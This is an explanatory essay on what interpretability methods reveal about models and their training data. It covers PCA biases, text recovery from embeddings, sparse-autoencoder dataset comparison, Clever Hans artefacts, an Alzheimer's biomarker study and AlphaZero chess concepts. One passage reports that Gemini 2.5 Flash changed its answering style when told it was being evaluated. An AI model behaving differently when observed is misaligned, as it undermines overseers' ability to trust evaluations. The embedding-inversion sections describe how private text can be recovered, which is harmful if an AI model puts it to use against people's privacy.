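where h_i is the activation vector for input i, m is the average vector, and ĥ_i is the best linear prediction of h_i from the property alone. This is a probe in reverse, since it predicts the activations from the property. In a follow-up, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, report that the easy property explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one around 5%.

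PCA then misses the hard property because it ranks directions by variance. Suppose the easy property produces a variance of 10 along one direction, the hard property produces a variance of 1 along another, and three irrelevant directions have a variance of 3 each. The total is 20, so the easy property explains 50% and the hard one 5%. The hard property's direction ranks fifth, so a two-dimensional plot leaves it out. The output layer can still read the property without error by giving its direction a larger weight, and a linear probe would find it in the same way.

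Similarity analysis has the same weakness, because it compares distances. In the example, the squared distance between two inputs is 40 if they differ only in the easy property and 4 if they differ only in the hard one. The easy property therefore largely determines the table of distances, and a network that computes both properties looks much like one that computes only the easy one.

Both effects appeared in the trained networks. A plot of the first two principal components showed two clusters matching the easy property, and the hard one made no visible difference. When Lampinen and colleagues deleted all but the top two components from one network's activations, it still reported the easy property perfectly but did no better than chance on the hard one, and it needed at least four components to do better. t-SNE showed the hard property somewhat better at first, but not once the network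 had to report several easy properties as well. When networks were compared, two that both computed hard properties could look less similar to each other than to a network that computed only easy ones.

The hard property mattered to the network despite its low variance. The researchers took the difference between the activations predicted with and without a property, and added or subtracted multiples of it. This reversed the network's answer about that property without affecting the other answer, and the hard property required a smaller change than the easy one.

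### What else affects the variance

Part of the gap comes from the order of learning. The networks learned the easy property almost at once, and its variance kept growing long afterwards, especially while they were learning the hard one. Training a network on the hard property first narrowed the gap but did not close it.

The rest seems to arise because a network can compute a hard property in several ways. To test whether exactly one of X and Y is true, it can check that at least one is true and that they are not both true, or it can check separately for "X without Y" and "Y without X". These methods have different intermediate results, so they produce different activations. A network may mix such methods, which spreads the relevant variance over many directions. Lampinen and colleagues therefore also counted the variance explained by every combination of the relevant entries (16 combinations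 for four entries). This removed the gap in networks that had learned the hard property first, but a large gap remained when networks learned both properties together.

Properties present in 10% of the training inputs also explained less variance than equally difficult ones present in 50%, although the networks' outputs were perfectly accurate for all of them. Part of this difference follows from the definition of variance. If a property moves the activations by a distance d, it produces a variance of 0.25d² when 50% of the inputs have it, but only 0.09d² when 10% do. The rarer property would therefore produce almost two thirds less variance even if the network responded to it just as strongly.

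In transformers that predicted several properties one after another, the earlier properties generally accounted for more of the variance in representations near the output. Properties with many possible values, such as which noun was the subject of a sentence, also accounted for more variance than properties with only two, such as whether the noun was plural.

These patterns vary too much for a viewer to correct a plot by a fixed rule. Colour, the easiest property to learn from pictures of single objects, accounted for the most variance in some image classifiers, but in ResNets shape accounted for the most. When each picture had three objects and each question had only two possible answers, colour and texture accounted for more of the ResNets' variance than shape. The experiments used small networks and artificial data, though Lampinen and colleagues cite a study of a ResNet trained on ImageNet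 with broadly compatible results.

#### What the researchers recommend

In their 2025 paper, Lampinen and colleagues advise researchers to compare several measures but doubt that any measure will solve the problem. Ignoring variance would be no better, because many directions with little variance contain only noise. Changing the activations gives stronger evidence, but researchers usually choose what to change using PCA, clustering or regression, so they may never test the properties that these methods miss. Lampinen and colleagues mainly advise describing a network's behaviour as completely as possible, over a wide range of inputs, and then looking for the activations behind each behaviour. If the network outputs the hard property and the known directions cannot account for this, the analysis is missing something.

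Someone who wants to learn about a dataset can list properties the inputs might have and train a probe for each. A probe can find a property with little variance, but only if somebody has thought of it. Maps are supposed to help people discover unknown properties, but they are still biased towards easy and common ones. Sparse autoencoders may not remove this bias. Lampinen and colleagues expect them to favour properties with high variance too, because they are trained to reduce the squared reconstruction error.

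### Recovering a text from its vector

A text embedding model turns a text into one vector, so that search programs can find texts with similar meanings. A t-SNE map of these vectors usually shows little more than which texts share a topic. Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023) showed in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* that a vector can contain much more than the text's topic. Their program, Vec2Text, took the vectors of Wikipedia passages cut to 32 tokens and recovered 92% of the passages word for word. Early attempts had recovered only an unordered collection of words, according to *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025).

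Vec2Text starts with a language model trained to guess a text from its vector. The program runs the guess through the embedding model to get a second vector. Another language model receives the guess, both vectors and the difference between them, and writes a corrected text. The program repeats this for up to 50 rounds, working on several candidates at once. In one example, the original text was a sentence about a German artist. The first guess had the right name but the wrong birthplace and year of birth, and the fourth round produced the exact sentence.

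Comparing vectors contributes most to recovering the text, although the language models' knowledge of Wikipedia also helps. Morris and colleagues trained a version that could revise its guesses but not see the guesses' vectors. After 50 rounds it recovered only 4.2% of the texts exactly, compared with 52.0% for the full version when both pursued a single candidate. Starting from random words instead of an informed guess made almost no difference.

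The method assumes that the user can run the embedding model on any text and has millions of texts with their vectors for training, and that two texts rarely share a vector. It works much better on short texts. For an OpenAI embedding model, the share of texts it recovered exactly fell from 60.9% at about 32 tokens to 8.0% at about 81. Even when it didn't recover a text exactly, it often recovered much of the content. From medical notes with invented patient names, it recovered 26% of the notes exactly but 89% of the full names.

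Recovering the text also depends on very precise vectors. Adding a little random noise to each number cut the reconstructed texts' BLEU score to 13% of its original value but made search results only about 2% worse. Exact wording therefore seems to depend on much smaller differences between vectors than topic does, which would explain why a map shows topics. Training the program on noisy vectors might make it more robust, but Morris and colleagues did not try this.

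Later studies support the main finding. In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) applied the method to newer embedding models and texts of 60 to 80 characters. Success depended on the kind of text. For one OpenAI model, they recovered 47.4% of health-related instructions and 24.5% of general ones, ignoring differences in capital letters and spacing. In *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion*, Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2025) recovered the key points of texts without training a separate program for each embedding model.

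### Do language models lose any of their input?

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that, with probability one, a language model of the usual type is injective, meaning it gives every prompt a different activation vector at its last token.

The proof concerns the weights for which any two different prompts would have the same vector. Suppose a model has a single weight θ and outputs θ for one prompt and θ² for the other. The outputs are equal only if θ is 0 or 1, and a number drawn at random from a continuous range has no chance of being exactly 0 or 1. Real models have billions of weights, but their outputs depend smoothly on them, in a sense mathematicians call real-analytic. For such functions, the outputs coincide either for all weights or for a set of weights with zero volume. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first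 possibility by constructing weights that give the two prompts different vectors. They then show that training has no chance of moving the random starting weights into the set where the vectors coincide.

The theorem assumes random starting weights from a continuous distribution, a finite number of training steps, and activation functions without sharp corners, which excludes ReLUs. It also treats weights and activations as exact numbers, whereas computers round them. To check real models, the researchers compared the vectors of 100,000 prompts, about five billion pairs, and found no two that matched. The same held when they rounded the weights of several models to four bits. Someone could still build a model that gives different prompts the same vector, for example by giving two words the same starting vector.

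The result is compatible with the view in *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) that transformers are not invertible in the strict sense because many of their components are not injective. A component may merge some of the vectors it could receive without merging any that come from actual prompts. Similarly, squaring is not injective for all numbers, since 2 and −2 both give 4, but it is injective for the numbers 1, 2 and 3.

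Nikolaou and colleagues also recover prompts in practice. At each position, their program tries possible tokens until one reproduces the observed activations, then moves on to the next. It recovered every token of 100 prompts from GPT-2's activations, in about 28 seconds per prompt. But it needs the activations at every position, while Morris and colleagues used one vector per text. The last vector alone identifies the prompt in principle, but the researchers leave an efficient way to recover the prompt from it to future work.

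The paper concludes that if a probe fails to find something in such a model, the information is not missing. This is correct for the exact activations, but it reveals little about what the model represents. The theorem also holds for untrained models, so a model does not have to learn anything to preserve its input. Someone who has recovered a prompt can count its letters to find out whether the number is odd, but the model may not have counted them.

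A computation can even use information that a plot of it does not show. Lampinen and colleagues give the example of homomorphic encryption, a way to calculate with encrypted data without decrypting them. Every intermediate result is present in encrypted form, but a plot of the numbers would look meaningless to anyone without the key. The technique is too slow for many practical uses, and they suggest that similar practical limits may lead neural networks to use simpler representations. The theorem does not cover image classifiers, so it does not show whether a VGG network trained on the merged labels has discarded the difference between airplanes and dogs or has only made it too small to find.

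## What have people learned about data by looking inside networks?

A picture that hides much of a dataset may still show people something they did not know about it. Olah calls the most ambitious version of this idea microscope AI. The blog post *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, which another researcher wrote after long exchanges with him, describes it as an alternative to AI systems that act in the world. Developers would train a network to predict a large body of data, inspect the network to see what it had learned, and use that knowledge in their own decisions. The post gives the example of Google Translate. People use it for its translations, but a microscope would let them study what the program has learned about languages in order to translate.

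The post quotes the telescope passage from Olah's 2015 essay as an earlier statement of the same vision. It also reports that he thinks microscopes are unlikely to compete with systems that act, so he has more hope for other uses of the same tools, especially checking a system before its release. On a small scale, researchers have already inspected networks and reported findings about texts, photographs, blood or chess. Specialists may already have known such a finding, or it may be true only of the network, so its value depends on what people knew before and on a check that doesn't involve the network.

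### Comparing collections of text

Researchers usually train sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to study a language model. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, used one to study texts instead. They ran each text through Llama 3.3 70B and used an SAE with 65,536 latents to encode the model's activations at every token. For each latent, they kept the highest value it reached anywhere in the text, so each text became a list of 65,536 numbers. About 61,500 of the latents had a short description, such as "mentions of dogs".

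The same reader and SAE process every text, so f stays fixed while X changes. If a latent is active in 300 of 1,000 texts from one collection and 100 of 1,000 from another, the difference of 20 percentage points must come from the texts. The latent's description may still be wrong, and the SAE may have no latent for the most important difference.

#### How chatbots differ

Jiang and colleagues first tested the method on data whose differences they knew, using film descriptions sorted by genre and answers that a single model had written in different tones. GPT-5 took the five latents whose frequency differed most and compared them to the true difference, giving 1 for a match, 0.5 for a related property and 0 for an unrelated one. The scores averaged 0.75 for the films and 0.8 for the tones.

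They then compared the chatbot Grok-4's answers to 1,000 prompts with those of nine other recent models. Grok-4 clarified ambiguities more often, by 20 percentage points, and invited further conversation more often, by 46 points. One prompt was a riddle about eggs in a carton that ended by asking how many had left "the basket". Grok-4 pointed out that the riddle had not mentioned a basket and went through several possible readings. In another comparison, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered programming problems with or without a note saying that it was being evaluated. With the note, it gave formal definitions in an academic tone more often, by 18 points.

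A language model checked these findings by reading every answer and judging whether it had the property described. The judge did not use the latents, so it could catch a wrong description. But it could also be wrong about what counts as clarifying an ambiguity, and only a person reading a sample of the answers could rule that out. Regular users of Grok-4 may have already noticed its habit, but probably not how much more common it was than in other models.

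As a baseline, the researchers had a language model read the answers to the same prompt side by side, list the differences, and then summarise or group its lists. This cost two to eight times as much as using the SAE, and the differences it proposed were smaller on average. The SAE is cheaper partly because researchers can reuse a text's list of latents in every later comparison, whereas a language model has to read the text again each time.

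#### Properties that occur together

The same lists can show which properties tend to occur in the same text. If p_i is the share of texts in which latent i is active, and p_ij is the share in which both i and j are active, the strength of the association is

NPMI = ln( p_ij / (p_i p_j) ) / (−ln p_ij)

The score is 0 if the two latents occur together as often as chance predicts, and 1 if neither occurs without the other. Suppose 10 of 1,000 texts are in Croatian and all 10 contain emojis. If no other text contains emojis, the score is ln 100 / ln 100 = 1. If 100 of the 1,000 texts contain emojis, the score is ln 10 / ln 100 = 0.5.

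A high score often reflects an obvious connection, such as texts about dogs also mentioning pets. Jiang and colleagues therefore kept only pairs of latents with a high score and dissimilar descriptions. To test the method, they hid ten synthetic texts with unusual combinations, such as Croatian with many emojis, among 990 texts from the Pile, a large collection used to train language models. The SAE method found the planted combinations. A language model that read the texts and listed correlations found or missed them depending on the order of the texts.

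In the unaltered Pile, latents for questions and answers occurred together with latents for software, and latents for biography with latents for lists of categories. The first pair came from discussions in the style of Stack Exchange, and the second from Wikipedia articles with their category tags. Both sites were already known to be major sources of the Pile. In a collection of internet comments, latents for offensive language occurred together with latents for race, gender and religion. This was also unsurprising, because researchers had published those comments to measure bias in text classifiers.

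#### A phrase in the training data

The most useful result came from the training data of Tulu-3, a chat model made by training Llama-3.1-8B on example prompts and answers. Jiang and colleagues analysed 10,000 of these examples and found that latents for mathematics, lists and the typesetting language LaTeX in the prompt tended to occur with a latent for hope in the answer. When they read the examples, they found mathematical solutions that contained the sentence "I hope it is correct". A language model that searched the same examples for correlations had missed this pattern.

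They then gave Tulu-3 new prompts that varied in five properties to test whether it had learned the habit. It produced the sentence particularly when a problem had several parts and involved a character, and sometimes even for programming questions. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, another chat model, never produced it.

This finding has better support than the one about Grok-4, because anyone can count how often the five words appear in the training data without using latents or a judge. Tulu-3's developers caused the pattern themselves. According to their paper, they instructed the language model that wrote the examples to format its answers this way, although it is unclear whether they wanted Tulu-3 to pick up the phrase. A careful reader of that paper could have predicted that the phrase would be in the data, but probably not that it would appear in answers about programming.

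#### Groups that depend on the latents chosen

Unlike an SAE's latents, the numbers in a text embedding model's vectors have no descriptions, so users can't choose which properties to group texts by. Jiang and colleagues used both latents and embedding vectors to group 1,000 solutions to school mathematics problems. The embedding vectors grouped them by subject, such as money, time or counting objects. When the researchers kept only the 500 latents whose descriptions were closest to "step by step reasoning", the solutions fell into groups by style. One group used words like "first" and "then", another used connectives like "so" and "since", and a third was more direct.

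A language model tested how clear the groups were by trying to assign each solution to its group using only the groups' descriptions. It was right for 55–75% of the solutions in the three style groups and 42–98% in the three subject groups. In the embedding model's space, the style groups were only slightly tighter than random sets of solutions, so a map of those vectors would have hidden differences in style that are present in the text. Solutions can differ in subject and style at the same time, so neither grouping is the only correct one.

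Searching for texts by property shows a similar contrast. For the query "model stuck in repetitive loop", the embedding model returned a text about loops, while the SAE returned a text that kept repeating the same French words. Across six collections of 10,000 texts, the SAE generally matched or outperformed the other search methods. It did best on chatbot answers and similar texts, which resemble its training conversations. This fits the earlier evidence that the training text affects which latents an SAE learns.

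Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this dependence and other weaknesses. One is feature absorption, in which a specific latent takes over some cases that a more general one should cover, so the general latent's measured frequency is too low. SAEs also take more compute to run than ordinary embedding models, and they were not designed to measure how similar two texts are.

### Discovering unknown concepts

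These results seem to conflict with several studies in which SAEs did worse than simple methods. The paper *Position* describes two. In one, which used 113 yes-or-no tasks such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player, classifiers trained on SAE latents did no better than classifiers trained directly on the activations. In the other, which used 500 concepts, prompting a language model worked better than an SAE both for detecting a concept in a text and for making a model write about it. After such results, an interpretability team at Google DeepMind announced that it would give SAE research a lower priority.

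*Position* reconciles the two sets of results by distinguishing between acting on known concepts and discovering unknown ones. A user who wants to find texts about basketball can name the concept, so many methods will work, and the SAE is at a disadvantage because its reconstruction contains less information than the original activations. But the other methods are less suited to listing candidate concepts when nobody knows which one matters.

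The paper's main example studies how many readers engaged with different news headlines. The researchers trained an SAE on vectors of the headlines, picked the latents that predicted engagement, and had a language model describe them. Compared with topic models or asking a language model for ideas, this method produced more hypotheses that were statistically significant and that people rated as helpful.

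A concept counts as unknown here if the researcher could not have named it as the answer beforehand. Surprise is a familiar concept, for example, but a researcher might not know that it predicts clicks. Most of the findings by Jiang and colleagues would meet this fairly low standard.

The better part of the argument is that researchers can check a hypothesis without relying on the latent that suggested it. If a latent suggests that surprising headlines attract more readers, someone can label the headlines for surprise directly. An unreliable latent then wastes some of the researcher's time, which is less harmful than in a detector, where every mistake the latent makes is a mistake in the result. Instability between random seeds also does less harm for this reason, because the seed can affect which hypotheses appear but not whether a direct count supports them.

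The distinction between known and unknown concepts is less sharp than the title of *Position* suggests. In Jiang and colleagues' search task, the SAE did well even though users name the property they want. *Position* allows for this and mentions other recent successes with known concepts. It also acknowledges that some researchers may consider acting on known concepts the more important problem.

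### Artefacts in photographs

In *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (2019), Lapuschkin and colleagues made a famous discovery about PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of labelled photographs, by examining why image classifiers for it worked. The title refers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching the people around it for clues.

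Lapuschkin and colleagues used a method called layer-wise relevance propagation. It starts with the classifier's score for "horse" and passes it backwards through the layers, giving each unit a share according to its contribution, until every pixel has a share. The result is a heat map of the photograph. For one classifier, of an older type than today's deep networks, the heat maps of many horse photographs highlighted a bottom corner, where there was no horse but a small line of text crediting an archive of horse pictures. To avoid looking through every heat map, the researchers also grouped similar ones automatically, and the photographs with the text formed their own groups.

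Two tests confirmed that the classifier relied on the text. When the researchers removed the text from a horse photograph, the classifier no longer recognised the horse, and when they pasted it onto a photograph of a car, the classifier reported a horse. While these tests concern the classifier, the discovery about the data is that roughly a fifth of the horse photographs carried the text, which anyone can confirm by looking at them. This reflects how the dataset's makers collected the photographs and reveals nothing about horses themselves. Researchers had used the dataset for years, but high test scores didn't expose the problem because the test photographs contained the same text.

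Using the text helped the classifier match its training labels, which marked the photographs that showed horses. Kauffmann and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models*, found that networks trained without such labels have similar problems. They extended relevance propagation to show which parts of two images make their representations similar. A network trained on medical images and captions represented some chest X-rays similarly partly because of the writing on them. The researchers also studied programs that look for defective products without being trained on labelled defects. One relied on very fine detail, so resizing the images differently could make it miss defects.

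People who use maps to explore a dataset can misread the groups they see. A map of the X-rays' representations might show a group of images that share a style of annotation, and a viewer could easily mistake them for images of patients with the same illness. The group would reflect a real pattern in the dataset, but the viewer would learn little about the patients from it.

### A signal for Alzheimer's disease in blood

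Lapuschkin and colleagues could immediately recognise the line of text as an artefact. A discovery is much harder to judge when nobody knows what the right answer looks like.

Pleiades is a network with seven billion weights that the company Prima Mente trained on 1.9 trillion tokens of human DNA. Each token stands for one letter of the genetic code or for a methyl group, a chemical mark on the DNA that helps regulate genes. Some of the training data was cell-free DNA, short fragments that cells release into the blood, mostly when they die. Prima Mente then took blood samples from 81 people in an Oxford study, about half of whom had an Alzheimer's diagnosis, and trained a classifier on Pleiades's activations to identify those with the diagnosis.

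*Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, published in January 2026, describes how Goodfire, an interpretability company, investigated what the classifier relied on. Linear probes on the last layer of Pleiades predicted a fragment's methylation and length accurately, but were less accurate at predicting where in the genome it came from. To find out which properties the classifier used, Goodfire also trained a sparse autoencoder on that layer and used derivatives to estimate how much each latent contributed to the classifier's output. Nine latents accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine correlated strongly with fragment length.

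Goodfire had expected methylation to matter most, because earlier research had linked Alzheimer's to changes in methylation. Cancer researchers already use fragment lengths for early detection, but according to Goodfire nobody had systematically applied them to Alzheimer's.

#### The curve of fragment lengths

Much of the DNA in blood comes in fragments of about 167 letters. That is the length that wraps around one nucleosome, plus a short linking piece. A nucleosome is a spool of proteins that packs DNA inside the cell. Goodfire plotted Pleiades's representations of fragments on three principal components and found that they lay along a U-shaped curve in order of length. The curve bends irregularly near 147 and 167 letters, which Goodfire interprets as a sign that Pleiades uses extra capacity to represent these lengths.

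The U shape is weak evidence. Like the curve of years in language models, it may mean only that fragments of similar length have similar representations. The bending near particular lengths would be more informative, but it is hard to interpret because Goodfire reports a minimum of curvature at 167 letters in its results and a peak there in its discussion.

#### A classifier without the network

Goodfire then tested the hypothesis without Pleiades. It computed seven measures of fragment length, such as the median length and the share of very short fragments, for each of 354 regions of the genome, giving 2,478 candidate measurements per person. The company ranked each person's measurements, repeated its selection on 100 random resamples of the 81 people, and kept the 11 measurements it selected at least 90 times. It then used these in a logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of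 them into a probability.

The test set was 25 people from a separate study called OPTIMA, some with the disease and some without. Goodfire reports the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy person. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect classifier gives 1. If 12 of the 25 were patients, for example, there would be 12 × 13 = 156 pairs of one patient and one healthy person to compare.

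| Measurements used | AUROC on OPTIMA | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Estimated cell types | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

An AUROC of 0.56 would make the length classifier almost useless, while 0.95 would make it excellent, and 25 people are too few to tell which is closer to its true performance. The intervals for length and methylation also overlap considerably. All the classifiers were tested on the same 25 people, so the overlap doesn't prove that they are equally good, but Goodfire gives no interval for the difference between them. The results are stronger evidence that length is worth testing further than that it generalises better than methylation.

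Goodfire also tested its final classifier on people with Parkinson's disease, where it reached an AUROC of only 0.51. The company takes this as a sign that the signal is specific to Alzheimer's. But the result would have been the same if the classifier had relied on a quirk that the two Alzheimer's studies shared and the Parkinson's study lacked.

#### Biology or blood tubes?

Goodfire warns that its method shows what the model's predictions depend on, but not whether that comes from the disease or from how people collected the data. Fragment length might reflect what happens in the brain, or it might correlate with some other difference between the patients and the healthy people. The company says only laboratory experiments can establish a biological mechanism.

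Many such confounders are possible. *Circulating Cell-free DNA Fragmentomics Detection and Beyond* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that the type of collection tube and the delay before processing can change the distribution of fragment lengths. In one common type of tube, a delay lets white blood cells release more DNA into the sample. Storage temperature, repeated freezing and the chemistry used to prepare DNA for sequencing can also matter. If a clinic processed its patients' blood more slowly than that of healthy volunteers, a classifier could learn to tell the two groups apart by the effects of the delay.

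Goodfire's ranking of regions within each person offers some protection, because the order would stay the same if a tube shortened all of a person's fragments by the same amount. But DNA from white blood cells would affect some regions more than others, and ranking cannot remove that effect.

Liu and colleagues note that fragments with little methylation are generally shorter than those with a lot. Some of the signal in fragment length could therefore come from methylation, even though the classifier that used methylation directly did poorly. Fragment patterns also change with age, but the patients and healthy people in the Oxford study were well matched for age, so age is unlikely to explain what the classifier learned there.

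The available evidence from other groups does not settle the matter. *Advancing Personalized Medicine in Alzheimer's Disease* (Macías, Alba-Linares and colleagues, 2025) compared cell-free DNA from 35 patients and 35 healthy people. The median fragment length was 167 letters in the patients and 165 in the healthy people, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.45). This is evidence against fragments being generally shorter in Alzheimer's. It doesn't test Goodfire's classifier, which compares regions of the genome within each person and could work even if the overall median were the same in both groups.

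The study by Macías and colleagues also gives an example of a hidden technical variable. Many samples were contaminated with long DNA, distinct from the usual short fragments, and its amount correlated with the measured methylation (r = 0.445). Standard methods of measuring the amount of DNA cannot detect this contamination. Its share was 55% in the patients and 42% in the healthy people, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). After correction for the contamination and for the large number of positions tested, no single methylation position was significantly associated with Alzheimer's.

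Goodfire says that tests on larger groups are under way, and published accounts of Pleiades are no substitute for them. The abstract of *Generating and decoding methylated DNA with a Human Epigenetic Foundation Model* states that the network supports several tasks with cell-free DNA but does not mention Alzheimer's. The biotechnology magazine GEN reports an 89% success rate in detecting early Alzheimer's and Parkinson's, rising to 97% when combined with protein markers. It also reports a clinical study at 15 sites in the United Kingdom. The success rates come from the company's account of the full model, so they don't measure how well the simple classifier works. Even a very accurate model could be using a confounder, as the horse classifier did.

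### Chess concepts that grandmasters could learn

AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess from only the rules and games against itself, and became far stronger than any human player. Schut and colleagues (2025) looked in its activations for chess knowledge that strong human players lack, in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*.

When AlphaZero chooses a move, it explores many possible continuations. The researchers compared the activations along a continuation that it preferred with those along an inferior one, and searched for a direction v with

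v · h_preferred ≥ v · h_inferior

for many such pairs, using as few non-zero weights as possible. Each direction was a candidate concept, which the researchers could illustrate with the positions where it was strongest.

They then kept only the candidates that passed two tests. To check that a concept was teachable, they trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions illustrating it, and required that version to choose better moves in other positions of the same kind. To check that the concept was new, they measured whether activations from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct the direction better than activations from human games could.

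In one study, four of the world's leading chess grandmasters solved a set of positions, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then solved new positions based on the same concepts. All four did better on the new positions than on the first set.

Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to chess grandmasters is probably the closest anyone has come to microscope AI, because knowledge passed from a network to experts in the field. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* reports Olah's guess that networks' concepts become clearer as their abilities approach the human level, and then increasingly alien beyond it. At least some of AlphaZero's concepts were not too alien for grandmasters to learn, but the strangest ones may have been excluded because a weaker network had to be able to learn them too.

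The correct solution to each position was AlphaZero's own choice, so the players' improvement shows that they became better at predicting AlphaZero. Its strength suggests that its moves were also good. Four players are too few to separate the effect of learning the concepts from the effect of practising on unusual positions. The players also learned from examples, so they may be able to apply a concept and still find it difficult to put into words. But chess has no confounders like tubes or photo credits, because its rules define the whole subject. Anyone who doubts a move can analyse the position with another program or play it out.

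### X-rays and recorded race

In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022), Gichoya and colleagues trained ordinary image classifiers to predict patients' self-reported race from X-rays and other scans. For X-rays, the AUROC was between 0.91 and 0.99, and the classifiers also worked on images from hospitals that had not contributed to their training. Doctors know of no way to identify a patient's race by looking at an X-ray, and the researchers could not explain how the classifiers did it.

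The researchers tested the obvious explanations. Predicting race from body-mass index gave an AUROC of 0.55, and predicting it from the patients' diagnoses gave 0.61. Classifiers could still recognise race after the researchers had filtered the images so heavily that a person could no longer tell they were X-rays, and no single part of the body was essential. Heat maps like those that exposed the photo credit on the horse pictures did not help, because they did not highlight anything a radiologist could recognise.

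A heat map shows where a classifier's evidence is in an image, but not what the evidence is. The location is enough to identify a line of text in a corner. If the classifier relies on a slight difference in brightness or texture across the whole image, the heat map highlights almost all of it. When a classifier succeeds on X-rays from several hospitals, the X-rays must differ in some way, but its success doesn't show whether the difference is in the patients' bodies or in how the hospitals take the pictures.

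In *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays and mitigating these factors reduces underdiagnosis bias*, Lotter (2024) changed technical properties of the images, such as contrast settings and how much of the body was in view, and the classifiers' predictions about race changed too. Accounting for these factors also reduced a bias in networks that detect disease, which had missed illness more often in some groups of patients than in others. Technical differences therefore seem to explain part of how classifiers recognise race, though not necessarily all of it.

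In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, Glocker and colleagues (2023) used PCA, t-SNE and statistical tests to study how networks trained to detect disease represent patients of different groups. They warn that a network may encode race without using it to detect disease. The classifiers of Gichoya and colleagues predict race reliably, but no explanation proposed so far fully accounts for what in the images makes this possible.

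## Does understanding a model imply understanding its data?

Olah claimed in 2015 that understanding a model must imply understanding the data it works on. If he was right, anyone who worked out how networks predict race from X-rays would also learn what in the X-rays makes this possible. Whether he was right depends on what counts as understanding a model, and on whether "the data" means the dataset, the distribution or the phenomenon.

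### Olah's argument about support vector machines

The argument for the claim is in a footnote to *Visualizing Representations*. Olah was answering people who would rather use models that are easier to understand than neural networks, such as support vector machines (SVMs). An SVM sorts inputs into two classes by comparing each new input x with some of the training examples. It computes the score

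s(x) = b + Σ_i α_i y_i K(x_i, x)

where x_i is a training example, y_i is 1 or −1 depending on its class, and K measures how similar two inputs are. Training sets the weights α_i and the constant b. A positive score puts x in one class and a negative score puts it in the other.

The argument has three premises:

1. People understand SVMs.
2. People do not understand visual pattern recognition.
3. If a model that people understand could solve a task, people would understand the task.

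Olah concluded that neither SVMs nor any other model people really understand can solve visual pattern recognition. This follows from the premises, but premise 3 restates the original claim with a task in place of the data, so the footnote shows what the claim would imply without giving a separate reason to believe it. The implication fitted the facts in 2015, when neural networks were far ahead of SVMs at recognising objects in photographs. But that could also be because somebody has to choose an SVM's similarity measure K in advance, while a network learns its own representation.

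### The method and the trained model

People can understand how a model learns without understanding what it has learned. *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019) points out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. Students learn what these lines do and can change them to build other networks. The trained network consists of millions of weights, and although these can be printed out, nobody can say how they distinguish a cat from a dog.

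The same is true of SVMs. The formula above fits on one line, but an SVM trained on photographs may contain thousands of those photographs, each with its own weight. If premise 1 is about the formula, it is true, but premise 3 fails because the formula contains no information about cats or dogs. If premise 1 is about the trained SVM, it is doubtful. Either way, the argument doesn't show that SVMs can't recognise images. SVMs can recognise handwritten digits with few errors, and this did not explain to anyone how digit recognition works.

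Premise 3 is more plausible for trained models, but even there it depends on what understanding requires. Suppose a program stores the 60,000 training images of MNIST and gives each new image the label of the stored image with the most similar pixels. The program gets most digits right, and each answer is easy to explain by pointing to the closest stored image. A person could follow every answer and still learn little about how 3s differ from 8s. Olah could reply that nobody understands this program until they know what the stored 3s have in common. Understanding would then require a short description of the trained model, not just a complete one.

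Lillicrap and Kording also think that understanding requires a short description, and they doubt that one exists for most interesting networks. They compare tic-tac-toe with Go. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules can never lose. Go has more than 10^(10^48) possible games, and nobody knows a short set of rules for playing it perfectly. Each additional rule improves a player's game a little, and the remaining rules still matter however many the player knows.

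They expect recognising objects to be more like Go. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that a famous song is about red ones. No general principle implies these facts, so a system that uses them has to store them, along with similar facts about thousands of other things. By 2019, researchers could not readily compress networks trained on ImageNet below about 100,000 weights, and even the compressed networks were not readable.

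This supports part of Olah's view. If most of what a trained network contains comes from the world, nobody can describe the network fully without describing a good deal of the world. But Lillicrap and Kording suggest for that reason that researchers should study how networks and brains learn, because what they have learned may be too complicated to understand. They set a high standard for understanding, which is a description good enough to build a working system from. Nobody could rebuild the model behind Olah's map of Wikipedia from the map's five regions, but people still learned something about Wikipedia from them.

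### What a model implies about its dataset and distribution

Even perfect knowledge of a trained model is not enough to work out which dataset it was trained on. Suppose a model is the straight line fitted to three points by least squares, and that line is y = x. The points could be (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2), which all lie on the line. They could also be (0, 1), (1, −1) and (2, 3), which give the same line although none of them lies on it.

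Olah gives a possible answer in another footnote, where he describes a network as a function whose domain is the "data manifold" it was trained on, the region of input space where the training data lie. A function includes its domain, so on this definition, fully knowing the network requires knowing which inputs are in that region. The claim is therefore true by definition for that region, but the knowledge has to come from the data, because the weights do not list those inputs and the network will process any grid of pixels of the right size.

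#### Reliance and accuracy

A trained model can support conclusions about the data distribution if it is also accurate on new data. Suppose a classifier labels images of the ten digits, which are equally common, using only the amount of ink in each image. If the amount of ink were unrelated to the digit, the classifier would be right 10% of the time, whatever rule it used. If it is right for 20% of a large set of new images, the amount of ink must differ between digits. In general, if a model is accurate on held-out data because it relies on an input property, that property is predictive in the distribution those data came from.

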